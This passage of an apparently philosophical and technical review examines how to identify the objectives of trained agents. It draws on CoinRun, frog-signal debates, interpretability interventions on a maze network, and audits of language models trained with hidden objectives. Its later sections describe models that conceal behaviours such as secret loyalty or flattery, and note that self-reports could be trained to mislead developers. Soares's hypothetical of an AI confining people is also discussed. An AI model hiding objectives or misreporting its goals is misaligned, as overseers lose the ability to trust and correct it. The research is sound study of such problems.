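Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that "get the cheese" is only one of many goals the mouse might have. It may want that particular piece or any cheese, or it may only want to stop being hungry. They generalize the problem by comparing a goal described by the statements $p_1,\dots,p_n$ with one that adds a further statement $p_{n+1}$. If the extra statement was true every time the mouse succeeded, the mouse's behaviour fits both goals. In CoinRun, "touch the coin" and "touch the coin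 within 1,000 steps" form such a pair, because every level ends after 1,000 steps.

An experiment can often distinguish two such goals. For example, we could swap the cheese for another piece and see whether the mouse still goes for it. But we can always add another statement about what the mouse wants, and some of the questions are about how we use words. We would have to decide whether a mouse that is equally happy with cream cheese counts as wanting cheese.

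Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help determine its goal. Two systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms, and a goal can depend partly on the system's surroundings. A mouse that searches only for something yellow may still count as seeking cheese if the yellow things it finds are cheese. To test whether goals leave a readable trace, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

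That result shows only that these classifiers could not identify the task from raw weights. Each network may still have learned one task rather than the other, and running it on samples from both would probably have shown which. The granularity problem is harder to dismiss. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system.

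### Agency and frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that we cannot judge whether a system meets any of the four conditions it adopts for agency without making some prior choice. It calls the set of these choices a reference frame. The conditions are that the system has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal.

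For the condition about goals, Abel and colleagues note that we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° as having the goal of doing so. We can even describe a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals as meaningless requires another principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help us predict the system. Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof to later work.

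The objective we attribute to a CoinRun agent also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Abel and colleagues cite Nan Jiang's point that one can draw it around a whole network or around its last few layers. Suppose the early layers contain a coin detector. If the agent is the whole network, its objective may be to reach the coin. If the agent is only the last layers, the detector is part of its environment and its objective is to go wherever the detector's signal points, although both descriptions predict the same moves.

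Even if the answer depends on a frame, some answers are better than others. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or to the ground, but it has one correct value relative to each. If we choose the frame by asking which objective best predicts where the agent goes, "move right" is a better answer than Coin for the agents that Koch and colleagues tested. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames.

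### Caring about happiness and being good at producing it

Predicting an agent in familiar situations may not be enough to identify its objective, because two agents can behave alike there for different reasons. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (Soares, 2023) describes two AIs that tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. One cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases, so once it is powerful enough, it confines people to cells and fills them with opiates. The other is good at making people happy but doesn't care about it. Its behaviour came from a balance of other desires, such as for energy and memory, and that balance shifts after training.

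Soares thinks these problems need different solutions. Developers would have to correct the first AI's concept of happiness, but they would have to get the second to pursue one concept at all, instead of a mixture that happened to have good results. Soares compares the second AI to primates that invented contraception. They had never been pursuing a concept of genetic fitness, so they did not misapply one.

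Some readers disputed the distinction in comments. One argued that the first case is just an instance of the second, since both AIs had a wrong goal that matched the right one in training. This reader said that whether an AI has one goal or a thousand fragments of goals depends on how we describe it. Another defended the phrase "goal misgeneralization", saying it refers to a behavioural goal, much like Koch and colleagues' behavioural objective.

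The distinction is more than a choice of terms if the two AIs would respond differently to the same change. Correcting their concepts of happiness would change the first AI's plans but make little difference to the second's, because the second's plans do not depend on that concept. A developer who knew which internal states drive each AI could predict this difference before either had done any harm.

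### Flies, food and small dark things

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about animals. A frog catches flies by snapping at small dark things that move past it. The brain signal that triggers the snap could mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is something small, dark and moving. The table shows when the signal is correct under each reading.

| What sets off the signal | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
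|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | correct | correct | correct |
| another edible insect | mistaken | correct | correct |
| a pellet | mistaken | mistaken | correct |
| an experimenter's hand | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

If flies were the only small dark moving things in the frog's habitat, only the top row ever occurred there. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection therefore cannot have determined which reading is right. The usual reply, that there is selection only for traits that cause survival, does not decide between the readings, because both traits qualify. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, the frog got fed by detecting small dark things, so detecting them and swallowing something nutritious both helped cause its survival.

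Karen Neander reads the frog's signal as "small, dark, moving thing", because the frog's eyes and brain respond to those features and cannot respond to nutritional value. Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use the signal, which performed their function only when the frog caught something it could eat. This favours a reading such as "food".

### Learning history

Fred Dretske tried to settle such questions by looking at how a signal came to control behaviour. On his early, strict definition, a signal $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if $P(C\mid R)=1$ under the relevant background conditions. A signal represents what it has the function of indicating, and it acquires that function when it is selected, through evolution or learning, for indicating that condition.

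Dretske saw a difficulty with this in bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets align with the Earth's field and so guide the bacteria down to the oxygen-free sediment they need to survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. The magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate local magnetic north. Dretske suggested that a creature's signal represents the more distant condition if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it, because no fixed list of nearer signs then covers everything the signal responds to. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is eventually complete. For a trained network, the list is complete as soon as developers stop adjusting the weights.

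*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2021) presents Dretske's theory with a dilemma. If learning requires perfect correlation, the theory can assign one content to a signal, but it rules out the mistakes animals make while they learn. If a weaker correlation is enough, mistakes are possible, but the signal also correlates with many other things. For example, a bird's signal can correlate to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and dark specks.

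In ordinary CoinRun levels, the strict definition does not determine whether a signal that fires when the agent reaches the right-hand wall represents the wall or the coin. The coin is always at the wall, so the signal indicates both with probability 1. If the coin were elsewhere in 2% of levels, the signal would still indicate the wall with probability 1 but would indicate the coin with probability 0.98. Under the strict definition it would then represent only the wall, while under the weaker definition it could represent either.

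Buckner instead looks to the future, taking a representation's content to be whatever the agent's own error correction tends to bring it into closer contact with over time. If CoinRun training resumed with displaced coins, correcting errors in the critic's estimates of future reward would gradually tie those estimates to the coin. Their content might therefore be the coin, even though they currently peak near the wall. But if training never resumes, or if the coins stay at the wall, nothing corrects the estimates in that direction. The theory was designed for animals that keep learning, and its implications for a finished network are less clear.

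### What explains the other features

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, looks at how the candidate contents relate to one another. The main example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that fire when a small target moves across its field of view and that make it give chase. It catches its prey about 95% of the time. Suppose for simplicity that it eats only mosquitoes. Artiga's method has two steps:

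1. List the properties that explain why acting on the signal has succeeded in the past. The target was a mosquito, and it was small, winged and nutritious.
2. From this list, choose the property that best explains why the others occur together.

Being a mosquito explains why the target is small, winged and nutritious, but being small does not explain why it is nutritious. So the signal means that there is a mosquito. Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. None of these explains the presence of the others, so the method gives the content as "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper" and so on. Artiga accepts this result and regards "bug" as a reasonable approximation.

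Artiga's method would probably not choose between Coin and Wall. Neither the coin nor the wall explains the presence of the other. They occur together because the program that generates the levels puts them together. When two properties explain the rest equally well, Artiga includes both in the content, but "a coin at the wall" does not specify which one to pursue when they are apart.

### Accepting more than one answer

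Bergman (2024) argues in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* that theorists can accept that the frog's signal has several contents. Bergman defines a signal's indeterminacy profile as the set of contents for which the signal meets a theory's conditions. The profile of the frog's signal can include "there is a speck" and "there is an insect", but not a content about the first man on the moon, because nothing in the signal's history would give it that content.

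Each content in the profile captures a different aspect of the frog's signal. The signal is better evidence of a speck than of an insect, because specks trigger it, but the snap makes more sense if there is an insect. Snapping at a pellet is therefore correct in one respect and mistaken in another, and researchers who disagree about the frog may each be right about one aspect of the signal. Bergman notes that the theory may also allow unwanted contents like "an insect before a certain date or a pellet after it", and suggests excluding them by appealing to natural resemblance.

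This indeterminacy is easier to accept for the frog than for a CoinRun agent. The frog snaps at the pellet whichever content we assign, so our choice affects only whether we call the snap a mistake. But Coin and Wall predict different movements when the coin is halfway along the level. If the agent can see and reach the coin but always runs past it to the wall, its behaviour counts against Coin on any theory of content. So there can be a definite answer about which of two rival objectives the agent will act on, even if there is none about exactly how to describe that objective.

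### Contents with no human words

The question may also have a definite answer that nobody can put into words. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community where people's lifespans are falling for no known reason. An AI searches medical, weather, traffic and many other data and finds the crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may not match "disease", "violence" or any other human category.

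Cappelen and Dever suggest that we might learn the AI's category from examples. But they allow that even many facts about its extension might not reveal its intension. We could know many things the category applies to and still be unable to tell whether it applies to a new case. Some features that image classifiers rely on resemble such categories, since they predict labels but people cannot perceive them.

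If no human concept exactly matches the AI's, we might still find one that is similar enough for practical purposes, or one that covers part of the AI's category. We could also introduce a new word for whatever the AI sorts together. The mismatch matters for rules such as "do not harm people", because an AI that lacks our concept of harm cannot follow the rule exactly as we mean it. Cappelen and Dever think we could look for one of the AI's concepts that depends on similar facts or plays a similar role.

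### Interpreting a system from the inside

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) sets out a programme for finding out what AI systems believe and want. Donald Davidson and David Lewis had earlier discussed how we could interpret a person from scratch, given only the person's behaviour (Davidson) or all the physical facts about the person (Lewis). For a neural network, Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts, such as its weights, internal activity, inputs and training history.

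A realist about objectives can use this to answer the frog problem and similar problems. Two networks may act identically in every situation anyone has tried but work differently inside, and that difference may determine what each does next. Chalmers's interpreter might have enough evidence to tell the two networks apart, whereas Davidson's would not.

The aim is a "thought log" that records a system's beliefs and goals as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a confidence of 80% that a particular queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because a system in which the concepts of killing and humans are both active may be planning to kill or following a rule against it. Such a list would also fail to distinguish a system that believes a war has begun from one that has war as a goal.

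Chalmers explains that theories of content mostly rely on information or on use. Information is what a state correlates with, as in Dretske's theory, and use is how the state affects later processing and behaviour. Researchers can study information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity. They can study use with an intervention, which changes that activity to see what follows.

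Kenneth Li and colleagues combined probing with intervention in a network trained to play the board game Othello. They trained probes that could predict from the network's activity which pieces were on which squares, then altered the activity to represent a white piece where there was a black one. The network's next moves suited the altered board. This showed that the network used the information, whereas a probe alone would have shown only a correlation.

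Goals are harder to detect in a network than beliefs. To train a probe, researchers need examples with known answers. They can check the state of an Othello board, but they can't directly observe a network's goals. Chalmers says it is not obvious how to extend probes to goals without independent information about them. A written chain of reasoning may include an explicit goal, but it can be incomplete or misrepresent what led to the answer.

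### A test for Coin and Wall

Researchers can still use interventions to separate two objectives without a probe for goals. Suppose they have found one signal in a CoinRun agent that tracks the coin's position and another that tracks the right-hand wall's. They pause an ordinary level when the agent is halfway along and both the coin and the wall are to its right. They keep the image fixed and replace the coin signal with one taken from another level when the coin was to the agent's left. Then they restore the coin signal and alter the wall signal in the same way. The table shows which way the agent should go.

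| The agent pursues | No change | Coin signal points left | Wall signal points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | right | left | right |
| Wall | right | right | left |
| "Move right" | right | right | right |

Ordinary levels can show only the first column, where the three objectives agree. The objectives differ in the other columns, although nothing on the screen changes. For CoinRun itself, moving the coin is easier. The method would be more useful when developers cannot build the situation they want to test, provided they can find the relevant signals and know what each one tracks.

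### Cheese signals in a maze network

The closest real experiment studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region in the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied this 3.5-million-weight network with the cheese in other places.

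In about 5,000 mazes, the network reached a square where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split. It went to the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which still helped predict the choice after controlling for path length. The network thus seemed more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even if the path there was long.

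Neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" describes such a network correctly. Mini and colleagues attribute several goals to it, which take effect in different conditions. One could equally attribute a single goal that weighs cheese against the corner according to distance. The two descriptions could predict the same movements, so Rajcic and Søgaard may be right in this case that there is no further fact about which objective the network learned.

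Mini and colleagues then inspected the 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. They found 11 channels that were active at the grid position corresponding to the cheese. To test these channels, they ran the network on one maze but gave the 11 channels the values they had taken in another maze. The table shows how often this changed the network's preferred move at the square where the routes split, across 200 mazes.

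| Position of the cheese in the other maze | Preferred move changed |
|---|---|
| same as in the original | 11% |
| different | 40% |

The network received the same maze as input throughout, so the difference shows that these channels help direct it according to where the cheese is. The intervention may also have worked in some of the other 60% of cases, because cheese in two different places can lie along the same corridor, and the network sometimes doesn't go to the cheese anyway. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some information about other things.

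An even smaller change could redirect the network. Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels, in a channel that tracks the cheese, to a large positive value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It did not go to every target they chose, and it was harder to steer to places far from its usual path to the corner. They scored how readily it headed straight for a target, on a scale from 0 to 1. In small mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they altered one channel and 0.695 when they altered all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better still, so the network must have also tracked cheese in ways they had not found.

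### Auditing models for hidden objectives

Researchers have since tried to discover objectives that other researchers had trained into language models. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues introduced the alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues trained a misaligned model using a reward model with exploitable flaws, then judged auditing techniques by how much each helped diagnose the problem.

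*AuditBench* (Conmy and colleagues, 2026) made such tests repeatable. It provides 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models about these behaviours does not reveal them. An automated investigator examined the models with various sets of tools.

The investigator did best with tools that used only the models' behaviour, especially ones that had other models write a wide variety of prompts. Tools for examining a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but less, even though internal evidence can in principle settle questions that behaviour leaves open. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations.

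An auditor's success is also limited evidence about objectives, because the investigators had to match the behaviour that the researchers implanted, and a behaviour is not always an objective. Chalmers makes this point about a feature in a language model that is active when the model flatters people. A model can flatter without having the concept of flattery, let alone the goal of flattering, and may, in Soares's terms, only be good at flattering.

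*Spilling the Beans* instead trains models to report their own objectives, which requires no access to their internal activity. Models may be able to do this, since models that other researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure. But training also shapes these reports, so a model might learn to report what its developers would believe, like the evaluation simulator of Friedl and colleagues.

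### What a redirected action reveals

When editing a coin signal in an agent's network redirects the agent, the edit shows how the agent acts in a case that never occurred. This is evidence about the objective's intension, which covers merely possible cases. It can also be better evidence than another test level, because understanding the mechanism can support predictions about a range of levels. For example, if the coin signal sets the agent's direction and no other part of the network can override it, the agent will follow displaced coins wherever it can see them.

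The second condition is hard to establish. Mini and colleagues could redirect their network without having found everything that tracked cheese, and a component that controlled behavior only in rare circumstances would be even easier to miss. An edit can also put the network into a state that no image would produce. Copying values from another maze reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the other channels still hold values from the original maze.

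The signal itself raises the same problem as the frog. A channel that is active where the cheese is may track cheese, anything yellow, or anything the network is about to approach. To separate cheese from yellow things, researchers would have to show the network something yellow that is not cheese and see whether the channel responds, because moving the cheese leaves it yellow. This test would be worth doing because Brown and Young found that colour mattered more than shape in a similar maze.

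Some rival readings of a network's objective will remain however many images researchers test. Suppose two games produce identical images, but the yellow disc is a coin in one and a button in the other. The same network would work in exactly the same way in both. If its objective is about coins in one game and buttons in the other, the difference comes from its surroundings. Chalmers recommends describing such contents in terms that do not depend on the surroundings, so here we could say that the network's objective is about yellow discs.

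Coin-91 can be another such reading. If no part of the network represents Coin-91's clause about the wall, no edit will make the agent act on that clause. We could still describe the agent as pursuing Coin-91 without making a false prediction, but the clause would not help explain anything the agent does.
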